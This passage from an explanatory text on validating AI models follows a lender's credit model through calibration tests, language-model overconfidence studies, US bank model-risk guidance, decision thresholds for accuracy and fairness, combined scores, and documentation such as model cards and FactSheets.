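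The lender's refusal letters need a slightly different test, because the language model that writes them did not make the decisions. A letter that gives the wrong reasons can still read well and be accepted by a judge model. The validator can take 200 refused applications, edit each one so that the scoring model's top reasons change, and generate new letters. If 184 letters change to match, the rate is 92%, with an interval from 87% to 95%. The validator should also read the 16 that did not match, since each would have given an applicant the wrong reasons.

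## Calibration: testing a model's own confidence

The lender's model produces a recommendation for each applicant and a probability that the applicant will repay. A loan officer who sees 55% may check the application by hand, and the lender may charge more interest when the probability is low. Both decisions depend on the probability being accurate, so the validator should test it like any other property. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) lists predictive uncertainty among the properties to test in nearly every AI system.

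### Sources and forms of uncertainty

The uncertainty in a prediction comes partly from noise in the outcome and partly from the model's limited knowledge. To separate the two, the developers can train several models on resampled data and compare their predictions. Suppose two applicants each get an average probability of 55%. For the first, every model gives almost exactly 55%, so nearly all the uncertainty is noise. For the second, the predictions have a standard deviation of 15 points. If *p* is one model's prediction and *p̄* the average, the variance of the outcome splits into

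*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + Var(*p*).

The first term on the right is noise and the second is limited knowledge. For the second applicant, 0.2475 = 0.2250 + 0.0225, so limited knowledge contributes about 9% of the total. The true share may be higher, because models trained on the same records can all be wrong in the same way.

The right response to a model's uncertainty depends on the source of that uncertainty. For a language model, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) recommends declining to answer when the question is ambiguous, and looking up information or training further when the model lacks knowledge.

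Models express uncertainty in several forms. A classifier usually gives a probability for each outcome. A model that predicts a quantity, such as how much of a defaulted loan the lender will recover, can give an interval. Some models abstain and pass the case to a person. A language model can state its confidence in words ("I am 80% sure"), and it computes a probability for each piece of text it produces. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that one of these two measures can be well calibrated when the other is not. Most users see only the text, so a validator should usually test the stated confidence.

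### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability *p*, the event happens in a share *p*:

P(*Y* = 1 | *f*(*X*) = *p*) = *p*.

Few borrowers have exactly the same predicted probability, so the validator groups them into bands of similar probability, called bins. Suppose the lender's model recommends approval at 50% or more, and the results are as follows.

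| Stated chance of repaying | Borrowers | Average stated | Repaid | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 500 | 12% | 110 (22.0%) | 18.6% to 25.8% |
| 25% to 50% | 312 | 38% | 141 (45.2%) | 39.8% to 50.7% |
| 50% to 75% | 88 | 64% | 59 (67.0%) | 56.7% to 76.0% |
| 75% or more | 1,100 | 98% | 1,080 (98.2%) | 97.2% to 98.8% |

For each bin, a reliability diagram plots the share that repaid against the average stated probability, with an error bar on each point. A calibrated model's points lie close to the diagonal. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the bin's average probability rather than at the middle of the bin, which can be misleading. Here the probabilities are about right for people the model would approve and too low for those it would refuse. The error in the lowest bin hardly matters, since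 few lenders would accept even a 22% chance of repayment.

Lane counts 82 measures of calibration. The most common is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b/*N*) |*ȳ*_b − *p̄*_b|.

For the lender, it is 0.25 × 10.0 + 0.156 × 7.2 + 0.044 × 3.0 + 0.55 × 0.2, or 3.9 percentage points.

A low ECE does not make a model useful. Of the 2,000 borrowers, 69.5% repaid, so a model that gave every one of them a 69.5% chance would have an ECE of zero and could not tell a good borrower from a bad one. The Brier score penalises this. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0:

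Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Predicting 69.5% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.212. The lender's model scores about 0.104, if we treat everyone in a bin as having the bin's average probability. Miscalibration contributes only 0.003 of that, and the rest comes from people in the same bin having different outcomes. Because the Brier score is an ordinary average over cases, the usual standard errors and paired comparisons apply to it, but not to the ECE.

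### A perfectly calibrated model with a large error

The ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance deviations in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Even a perfectly calibrated model therefore has a positive ECE on any real sample. If a bin has *n*_b cases, the observed share typically misses the true one by √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*_b), and the average size of a bell-curve error is 0.80 standard errors. When the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, √(*p*(1 − *p*)) averages 0.39. With *B* equal bins, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is therefore about

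0.80 × 0.39 × √(*B*/*N*) = 0.31 √(*B*/*N*).

With ten bins, this is 2.2 points for 2,000 cases and 9.9 points for 100. If the lender's probabilities were spread this evenly and perfectly calibrated for both groups, the measured error would be about 2 points for group A and about 10 for group B, and the difference would be due only to group B's smaller size. A fairer comparison would be to repeatedly draw 100 people at random from group A, compute the ECE each time, and check where group B's ECE falls among the results.

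Using fewer bins reduces this bias but can hide real errors, because predictions that are too high cancel out those in the same bin that are too low. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, measured an error of about 2 points for an image classifier with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins. They used 25,000 test images, enough to rule out chance.

### Corrections, tests and intervals

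Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from weather forecasting that subtracts the part of each squared gap that chance would produce:

Σ (*n*_b/*N*) [ (*ȳ*_b − *p̄*_b)² − *ȳ*_b(1 − *ȳ*_b)/(*n*_b − 1) ].

The square root of the total is the root-mean-square calibration error. If the corrected total is negative, the validator reports zero. For the lender, the correction lowers the error only from 5.8 to 5.5 points. For a perfectly calibrated model tested on 100 cases in ten bins, the uncorrected error would be about 13 points, and the correction would remove nearly all of it on average.

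The choice of bins also affects the bias of the estimate. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated models whose true calibration error they knew, and found less bias when bins held equal numbers of cases than when they had equal widths. They also propose increasing the number of bins until a bin has a lower success rate than the bin with the next lower probabilities, and using the last number of bins before this happens. This method worked better than the debiased estimator for miscalibrated models, but worse for perfectly calibrated ones.

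To test whether the lender's ECE of 3.9 points could be due to chance, the validator can draw a random outcome for each of the 2,000 borrowers using the model's stated probability for that borrower, then recompute the ECE. Repeating this many times shows what a perfectly calibrated model would score. With these four bins, such a model would average about 1 point and rarely exceed 2, so the lender's model is miscalibrated.

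A confidence interval for the size of the calibration error is harder to compute. The ordinary bootstrap treats the chance deviations in the sample as real and then adds new ones by resampling. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) found in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* that bootstrap intervals contain the true value too rarely when the true error is small. Their method starts from a debiased estimate and uses different formulas for calibrated and miscalibrated models.

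They applied it to four language models answering 100 questions on business ethics. The usual ECE, with 20 bins, was 37, 14, 9 and 7 points. Only the first model was significantly miscalibrated. Sun and colleagues suggest that a developer whose interval touches zero can argue that its model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one. As with fairness, this argument is easiest to make with a small test, so the upper end of the interval is more informative than whether the interval touches zero. Lane points out that any real model will be found significantly miscalibrated if the test is very large.

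### Prediction intervals and conformal prediction

If a model gives intervals, the validator checks how many contain the actual value. Suppose the lender's recovery model gives 90% intervals for 1,000 defaulted loans, and 880 contain the amount recovered. The coverage is 88%, with a confidence interval from 85.8% to 89.9%, so the intervals are slightly too narrow. The validator should also report their average width, since an interval from zero to the full value of the loan would always contain the amount recovered.

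Conformal prediction builds intervals, or sets of possible outcomes, with guaranteed coverage for any model. The lender sets aside 999 borrowers whom the developers did not use for training. For each borrower, it computes a score equal to one minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. It takes the 900th smallest score as a threshold. For a new applicant, the prediction set contains every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold.

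If the threshold is 0.62, the set contains every outcome with a probability of at least 38%. An applicant with a 97% chance of repaying gets the set "repay". An applicant with a 55% chance gets "repay or default", which amounts to abstaining.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new applicant and the 999 borrowers are random draws from the same population, the applicant's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. The chance that it is among the lowest 900 is 90%, so

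P(the set contains the true outcome) ≥ 90%.

In general, for an error rate *α* and *n* borrowers, the threshold is the score with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. The guarantee still holds for a poor model, but its sets will more often contain both outcomes.

The 90% is an average over applicants. With 95% of applicants in group A and 5% in group B, coverage could be 91% for group A and 71% for group B and still average 90%. Coverage may also be lower for applicants whose set contains a single outcome, because a set containing both outcomes is never wrong. If half of all applicants had sets containing both, one in five of the single-outcome sets could be wrong.

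The lender can set a separate threshold for each group, which guarantees 90% coverage on average within each group. This is also an average over the samples the lender might have set aside, so coverage with any one sample can differ from 90%. With 999 people set aside, it is typically within about 1 percentage point of 90%, but with 100 people from group B it is typically off by about 3 points. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual without further assumptions or sets too wide to be useful. The guarantee also no longer holds if next year's applicants differ from the people set aside, so the validator should keep checking coverage on new cases.

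### IBM's toolkit

IBM researchers, including Varshney, released an early collection of these tools as free software. *Uncertainty Quantification 360* (Ghosh, Liao and colleagues, 2021) describes more than ten algorithms of two kinds. Intrinsic methods build uncertainty estimates into the model during training, while extrinsic methods add them afterwards, for instance with a second model that predicts when the first will be wrong. A lender that bought its model from a vendor would normally need an extrinsic method.

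The toolkit computes the ECE, the Brier score, reliability diagrams, and the coverage and width of intervals. It also includes recalibration methods, which adjust a model's probabilities to match observed outcomes. In one of Sun and colleagues' image experiments, a simple adjustment cut the calibration error from 20.4 points (interval 19.6 to 21.1) to 5.2 (4.3 to 6.0). The validator must measure the result on data that the adjustment did not use.

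*A Survey on Uncertainty Toolkits for Deep Learning* (2022) calls the toolkit's guidance on choosing a method and communicating the results a step in the right direction.

### How well language models know their limits

Language models tend to be overconfident, especially on hard tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older models and found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were underconfident on easy questions. On the hardest version of one task, predicting a person's age at death to within a year, their confidence was 34% when the true chance of being right was about 10%. Accuracy falls faster than confidence as questions get harder, so a validator should test calibration on questions as hard as those the model will face in use.

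In an extreme case from research mathematics, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its average stated chance for the 87 conjectures in the main analysis was 62%, but it resolved nine, or 10%, with an interval from 5.5% to 18.5%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. Letting the model choose the problems probably widened the gap, because it was more likely to choose problems whose difficulty it underestimated.

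Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the probabilities were still useful for ranking. When a conjecture the model resolved was compared with one it did not resolve, the resolved one had the higher stated probability 71% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. With only nine successes, the interval runs from roughly 52% to 91%, so the evidence for useful ranking is much weaker than the evidence for overconfidence.

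AI agents also overestimate their chances of success on everyday computer tasks. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success before starting. One small model predicted an 88% chance of success on a task that it then failed in all 32 attempts. On average, the largest model, GLM-5.2, was overconfident by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the two small models were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. Overconfidence here is average confidence minus average success rate. This measure has no upward bias in small samples, but overconfidence on some tasks can cancel out underconfidence on others.

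Some models do much better on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The paper ranks Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated and Gemini as the most accurate, but a tie to three decimal places on 200 questions cannot support a ranking.

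If a model states nearly the same confidence for every answer, users can't use the ratings to choose which answers to check. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 out of 100 for almost all its answers. Across models from six developers, 72% of wrong answers came with a confidence above 80. That figure alone does not prove miscalibration, since a calibrated model that stated 90% for 1,000 answers would get about 100 of them wrong. The stronger evidence is that answers with a confidence of 90 to 100 were right far less than 90% of the time.

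Developers rarely publish measurements of how well calibrated their models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They also cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks reward guessing, because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. If a benchmark instead gave one point for a right answer and took away three for a wrong one, a model would gain on average by answering only when it was more than 75% sure.

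## How validators turn test results into a decision

The lender's validator knows that the model is about 85% accurate, that its selection-rate ratio is about 0.80, and that its probabilities are too low for weaker applicants. These results alone can't settle whether the lender may use the model, because that also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and what the lender would do without the model.

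### The US guidance for banks

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk, with SR 26-2. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

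The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* bases the amount of scrutiny a model receives on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model, measured for example by the size of the loan portfolio it covers. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. A model that helps meet a regulatory requirement, for instance, generally carries more risk than one that does not. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material. The lender's model makes a recommendation on every application, so it would need thorough validation.

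Sound practice also includes "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. If the head of lending can ignore the validator's finding about group B, the lender does not have effective challenge.

To assess conceptual soundness, a validator examines the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. Where the theory behind a model is hard to assess, interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical. In outcomes analysis, the validator looks for large errors, or errors that persistently fall outside the bank's own performance thresholds. The regulators set no thresholds. Either kind of error may lead the bank to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Monitoring continues after approval because customers,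 products and markets change.

A bank can also choose an option between approval and refusal. If it urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can explain the model's limitations to the relevant people and add controls, such as limits on its use. For example, the lender might use its model only for small loans while the validator collects more data.

The same principles apply to models from vendors, who may keep the code, data or method secret. The bank should still learn enough about the design and development data to judge the model, and should compare its outputs with real outcomes. If the bank customises the model, it should document and justify the changes.

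The guidance is not compulsory, and the regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may act, however, if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, because the regulators consider both novel and fast-changing. A large bank in the lender's position would have guidance for its credit model but not for the language model that writes its refusal letters. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must work out many questions about AI, especially agents, for themselves.

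The older text, SR 11-7, covers uncertainty more fully than the newer SR 26-2. SR 11-7 states that all models have some uncertainty and inaccuracy, which a bank can sometimes quantify with a confidence interval. It suggests using a range instead of a single figure to avoid spurious precision, and comparing outcomes with intervals around the model's forecasts. SR 26-2 uses the word "uncertainty" only once, in a warning about using a model beyond its intended purpose. Both texts are mainly about the uncertainty of a model's outputs, so a validator could follow either one and still report the 85% without an interval.

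Regulators have since begun to address the excluded systems. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for federal examiners. "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for AI, following an executive order.

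In its framework for bank use of super intelligence, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The framework covers testing and performance monitoring, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

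### Thresholds and bounds

Since the regulators set no thresholds, suppose the lender requires an accuracy of at least 84%. The estimate of 85% meets this requirement, but the lower bound of the interval, 83.4%, does not. The lender therefore has to decide whether the estimate, the lower bound or the upper bound must be at least 84% for it to approve the model. Using the upper bound would mean rejecting the model only when the evidence shows that its accuracy is below 84%.

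The table gives the chance of approving a model under each rule, depending on the model's true accuracy. The calculations assume a random sample of 2,000 borrowers and use Wilson intervals.

| True accuracy | Estimate at least 84% | Lower bound at least 84% | Upper bound at least 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 12% | 0.1% | 77% |
| 84% | 51% | 2% | 98% |
| 85% | 90% | 22% | Over 99% |
| 87% | Over 99% | 97% | Over 99% |

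Under the lower-bound rule, validators almost never approve a model that is only 83% accurate, but they reject one that is 85% accurate nearly four times in five. This gives developers a reason to pay for a larger test, because a good model then passes more often. The upper-bound rule gives them a reason to keep the test small, because a wide interval makes a poor model more likely to pass.

If the score stayed at 85%, the lower bound would reach 84% with about 4,900 borrowers. A model with a true accuracy of 85% would need a test on about 10,400 borrowers to have an 80% chance of passing. A validator who cares only about whether accuracy is too low can use a one-sided 95% bound, which is 1.645 standard errors below the estimate. For the lender, that bound is 83.7%, so the model still falls short of 84%.

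The choice of rule should depend on the cost of each mistake. Let *C*ₐ be the cost of approving a model that is below 84%, *C*ᵣ the cost of refusing one that is above it, and *P* the probability that the true accuracy is at least 84%. The expected cost of approval is (1 − *P*)*C*ₐ, and the expected cost of refusal is *PC*ᵣ. Approval is cheaper when

*P* > *C*ₐ / (*C*ₐ + *C*ᵣ).

With a flat prior, *P* is about 89% for the lender's model. If a wrong approval costs four times as much as a wrong refusal, *P* has to exceed 80%, so the lender should approve the model. If it costs 19 times as much, *P* has to exceed 95%, so the lender should not approve it. This formula treats 83.9% as a failure and 84.1% as a success, although the lender would hardly notice the difference. A fuller calculation would increase the cost the further the model falls short.

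Validators also need to justify the threshold. Piorkowski and colleagues note that it often depends on how the model will be used. A business may accept a weaker fraud model if fraud costs it little, but require more of a chatbot because customers quickly lose patience. The alternative to the model matters too. If the lender's current method is right in 80% of cases, rejecting a model with an interval of 83.4% to 86.6% would keep a less accurate method in place.

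The lender should fix the threshold and the rule before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, someone who wants the model approved could learn that the lower bound is 83.4% and then propose a requirement of 83%.

The lender also has to apply the rule to the right target quantity. If it plans to use the model on every applicant, including people it would have refused in the past, it needs the interval it obtained by lending to a random sample of them. That interval ran from about 77% to 83%, so the model would fail under all three rules.

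### When the evidence supports neither pass nor fail

The interval for the selection-rate ratio, 0.65 to 0.98, includes the four-fifths (0.80) threshold. It would still include the threshold if the validator tested about 480 people from group B and again found a ratio of 0.80. If the true ratio is exactly 0.80, the interval will usually include it however much data the validator collects. If the true ratio is 0.85, the validator would need about 1,600 people from group B to have a 50% chance of getting a lower bound above 0.80. Group B now makes up 5% of applicants, so that would take about 32,000 applications.

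The validator can collect evidence on the selection-rate ratio fairly quickly, because the ratio depends only on the model's recommendations. The lender can run the model on new applications without acting on its output. Evidence on the equal-opportunity gap takes longer, because the validator has to wait to see who repays.

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose four responses to a fairness gap in place of pass and fail.

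| Response | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mitigate | The gap is probably large enough to matter, and the estimate is precise and based on enough people |
| Collect data | The gap may be important, but the interval is too wide or the group too small |
| Monitor | There may be a problem, but the evidence does not yet justify changing the model or collecting data specially |
| No action | The evidence does not currently support intervening |

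Validators decide whether to act on a gap between two groups by considering the size of the observed gap, the probability that the true gap is large enough to act on, the width of the uncertainty interval, and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. How much evidence they need depends on the cost of intervening, the harm from waiting, and whether the lender could reverse the decision.

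Suppose the lender considers an equal-opportunity gap of more than 5 points worth acting on. The observed gap is 7 points, and the probability that the true gap exceeds 5 points in either direction is about 67%. The interval is 22 points wide, and only 60 people in group B repaid. With this much uncertainty, the lender has reason to collect more data. If 600 people in group B had repaid and the approval rates were the same, the probability would be about 86% and the interval 8 points wide, which would make a much stronger case for changing the model.

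Fan and Wang tested their rule in simulations, where they knew which gaps were real. Their error measure weights a missed gap more heavily than a false alarm.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed gaps | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the observed gap alone | 37.4% | 16.1% | 1.195 |
| Act on statistical precision alone | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.624 |
| Always mitigate | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.505 |
| Combine the evidence | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.966 |

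The combined rule had about a tenth as many false alarms as the gap-only rule and less than a third as many missed gaps, but its average cost was only 19% lower, probably because collecting data and monitoring also have costs. A rule that can postpone a decision will make fewer wrong ones, so the error rates alone exaggerate its advantage. The results also show missed gaps for a rule that always mitigates, which is odd because such a rule should never miss one.

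Fan and Wang then calibrated the rule and applied it unchanged to five new kinds of simulated data. In four of them, its cost was within 2% of the best rule's for that setting. In the fifth, where gaps worth acting on were very rare, its cost was 54.5% higher than the best rule's because it triggered intervention too late. Its cost there was still lower than the gap-only rule's.

Fan and Wang also examined 38 audits of benchmark data. Acting on the observed gap alone would have led to mitigation in 32 of them. For those 32, the combined rule recommended mitigation in 8, data collection in 20 and monitoring in 4. Nobody knows the right response in these audits, so they show how much the rule changes decisions but not whether the new decisions are better. They also checked whether the recommendations stayed the same when they resampled the data, and they acknowledge that a stable recommendation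 may still be wrong.

If the lender uses the model while it collects data, people in group B may continue to lose loans unfairly. Fan and Wang accept that rare but serious harms may justify precautions before the usual evidence is available. The lender could set a deadline for collecting the data and, until then, have loan officers review all refusals near the cut-off.

### One overall score

A model can do well on accuracy and badly on fairness, so the lender also needs a way to weigh the dimensions together. One option is to combine them into an overall score, which can only be as good as the metrics in it. Piorkowski and colleagues want these metrics to be valid and reliable, and to apply to different types of model so that a validator can compare a decision tree with a neural network. They also want each metric to be monotonic, meaning that its score improves whenever the model improves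 on that dimension. Expected calibration error can fail this test because errors in the same bin can cancel out, in which case correcting some of them can make the score worse.

Readers should also be able to understand an overall score, which may require examples of good and bad values, and see how each metric contributed to it. Each metric's weight should reflect what the model is for.

Piorkowski and colleagues expect overall scores to be popular because people already use them for school grades, consumer products and energy efficiency. A score can also help an organisation with many models and few validators decide which models to examine first. But a regulator wants to know whether a model meets each legal requirement, while a business owner wants to know how it affects revenue, and a single score may not tell either of them. Adjusting the weights for each use makes the scores of different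 models harder to compare. Piorkowski and colleagues leave open how to resolve this conflict.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the lender averages accuracy and the selection-rate ratio, both on a scale of 0 to 100. Its model scores (85 + 80)/2, or 82.5. A model with 95% accuracy and a ratio of 0.70 would get the same score, despite a much lower approval rate for group B. The average hides the source of its uncertainty as well. The standard errors are 0.8 points for accuracy and 8.5 for the ratio. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average is

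√(0.8² + 8.5²) / 2 = 4.3 points,

and the interval runs from about 74 to 91. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 100 people in group B, but a reader who saw only the overall score would not know it. A safer approach is to set a minimum for each dimension and use the average only to decide which models to examine first.

### NIST's frameworks and measurement trees

In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* announced a draft method for planning assessments and combining their results. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation follows four stages to design an assessment around its own goals. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The framework is meant for systems ranging from statistical models to AI agents.

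Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, propose measurement trees, which combine results while keeping the parts visible. The raw data are at the bottom, and each point above summarises the points directly below it by a stated method. Suppose the data are two pairs of values, 1 and 3, and 2 and 2. If every summary is an average, both pairs score 2 and so does the whole tree. If every summary is a maximum, the pairs score 3 and 2, and the tree scores 3. The choice of method can therefore change the result, but readers can see which method the evaluators used.

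NIST used these trees for the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which measures how well an AI application works in realistic situations. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot in which seven applications from five organisations went through scripted tests, red teaming, and trials by ordinary users. Human annotators judged the conversations, and the red teamers and trial users filled in questionnaires. CoRIx converts all the answers to a risk score from 0 to 10.

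An application that planned meals had risk scores of 6.30 on the scripted tests, 3.39 on red teaming and 2.80 in user trials. The top of the tree takes the maximum, so the overall risk was 6.30, whereas an average would have given 4.16. The maximum is more cautious because good results on one kind of test cannot cancel out bad results on another. But Greenberg and colleagues point out that the high scores came from small samples and passed unchanged to the top of the tree. The pilot report, NIST (2025), lists only eight scripted prompts for meal planning.

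Taking the maximum also tends to select scores that are high by chance. If an application's true risk is 4 on all three kinds of test, and the scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will average about 4.8.

The 2025 trees did not carry uncertainty from the data up to the overall score. NIST named this as an area for development, and Greenberg and colleagues declined to rank the models because of it. They were considering the bootstrap as one approach, in which an evaluator would resample the testers together with all their conversations, recompute the whole tree each time and record the spread of the overall scores. The bootstrap would not give a dependable interval for the meal planner, because eight prompts are too few to resample.

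Validators can also use measurement trees to compare models without an overall score. One model ranks above another only if it does at least as well at every point in the tree. If a rival model is more accurate but less fair than the lender's, neither ranks above the other, and the lender has to decide openly how much accuracy it would give up for fairness.

### Five intervals at once

Suppose the validator reports a 95% interval for each of five dimensions. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing its target quantity, so the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 5 × 5%, or 25%. The validator can therefore guarantee only a 75% chance that all five intervals contain their targets (the joint coverage). If the errors were independent, joint coverage would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

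To guarantee 95% joint coverage, the validator can use a 99% interval for each dimension, which extends 2.58 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. The lender's interval for accuracy widens to 82.9–87.1%, and the interval for the selection-rate ratio widens to 0.61–1.05. The ratio's interval now includes 1, so the evidence that the model approves group B less often does not meet this stricter standard.

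The decision rule determines whether the validator needs wider intervals. Suppose the lender approves a model only if every dimension passes a lower-bound test. With ordinary 95% intervals, a model that falls short on fairness has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the fairness test. Requiring it to pass four other tests cannot raise that chance, so the validator doesn't need wider intervals to guard against wrong approvals.

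Requiring a model to pass every test makes validators more likely to reject a good one. If a good model has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing them all. To raise this to 90%, the validator needs to make each test large enough that the model has about a 98% chance of passing it.

The validator needs to correct for multiple testing, as in a search for weak slices, if the lender rejects any model that fails even one of the five tests, or if managers will look through all five results and focus on the worst.

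## Documenting results and communicating their uncertainty

The lender's validator has to write up the tests for people who took no part in them. If a regulator opens the file two years later and finds only "selection-rate ratio: 0.80", the regulator cannot tell whether the validator tested 100 people from group B or 10,000, whether those people were borrowers or applicants, or whether the lender still uses the same model.

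### What a record should contain

A stranger needs about a dozen facts to interpret a score. For the selection-rate ratio, the lender's record could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Group B's approval rate divided by group A's |
| Population | Future applicants who pass the lender's present screening |
| Sample | 2,000 borrowers from 2023: 1,900 in group A and 100 in group B |
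| Result | 1,140 approved in group A (60%) and 48 in group B (48%); ratio 0.80 |
| Interval and method | 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.98, from the standard error of the log ratio |
| Errors counted | Chance in which borrowers were in the sample |
| Errors left out | Clustering of borrowers by agent; changes in applicants since 2023 |
| Tests run | Three fairness measures on two groups; this one chosen in advance |
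| Threshold | 0.80, fixed before the test |
| Model | Version 2.1, which recommends approval at a 50% chance of repayment or more |
| Date | 14 September 2026 |
| Tester | The lender's validation team, independent of the developers |

The counts are the most useful entry because they let a reader recompute the rates, the ratio and the interval, or try a different method.

The gap's p-value of about 0.02 is fairly good evidence if it came from one planned comparison, but weak evidence if it was the lowest of 20. The record should therefore include the comparisons that showed no significant gap.

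Software can calculate the interval, but the validator has to list the errors that the interval leaves out and, where possible, should give their size. The record could add that the 85% accuracy applies to people who pass the current screening, and that the estimated accuracy for all applicants is about 80%.

The model's version and cut-off matter because the lender can quickly change either. If the lender raises the cut-off to a 60% chance of repayment, both approval rates will fall, probably by different amounts, and the ratio of 0.80 will no longer describe the model in use.

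### FactSheets and their readers

IBM's researchers based *FactSheets* on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a supplier states in writing, with evidence, that a product meets a standard. Such declarations are often voluntary, and the supplier does the testing, whereas a certificate generally requires tests by someone else.

A FactSheet covers a whole AI service rather than a single model. A speech translation service, for example, may use separate models to transcribe the speech, translate the text and speak the translation. A service can be unsafe even if each of its models is safe. The lender's credit model and letter-writing model could each do well in separate tests, yet the letters could still give applicants the wrong reasons for the credit decisions.

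Suppliers who test their own products can choose the measures and test conditions that make those products look best. IBM's researchers therefore wanted the industry to standardise these measures and conditions. They also thought that compulsory outside checks could hold back a new industry if it did not yet know which requirements made products safer.

Richards and colleagues propose a seven-step method for deciding what goes into a FactSheet. A small team first interviews the people who will read the FactSheet, then the people who will supply the facts. Half an hour with one person in each role is enough to start. The interviews cover what decisions the reader will make, how much they know about data science and lending, and which terms they need explained. The team then draws up a template of questions and tries to fill it in. Next, the suppliers complete the template themselves, and the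 readers judge whether the result helps them. The team then repeats the process for other roles.

Richards and colleagues developed the method while making nearly two dozen FactSheets, and concluded that no single template suits every model and reader. One weakness of the method is that readers may not ask for something they have never seen. A manager used to plain scores is unlikely to request a confidence interval. The interviewer could instead ask, "What would you do if the true ratio were 0.70?" If the manager would then reject the model, the record should include the interval.

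### Model cards

In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works under different conditions and for different groups of people. The original template included a place to describe how the results vary, for example with confidence intervals.

Model cards became common, but many are nearly empty. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 14% mentioned any risks. Of those, 96% had a risk section identical to one in a set of 2,672 cards. Copying is reasonable when a developer makes a small change to someone else's model, since many of the risks will be the same, but the copied text cannot include the results of testing the new version.

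### AI Verify's sample report

Singapore's AI Verify is a set of software and checklists that produces a report in a fixed format. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a 71-page sample report on an imaginary company's credit-risk model. The report covers 11 principles, with technical tests for three of them (explainability, robustness and fairness) and 85 checks on how the company works. The company had documentary evidence for 32 of the checks, had not carried out 29, and considered 24 not applicable.

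The sample report explains each test result in plain language and recommends a response. In the robustness test, accuracy fell from 50% on the original data to 26% on altered data, and the report suggests ways to make the model more robust. But there are only two possible answers, so tossing a coin would also be about 50% accurate. A validator should reject this model before considering its robustness.

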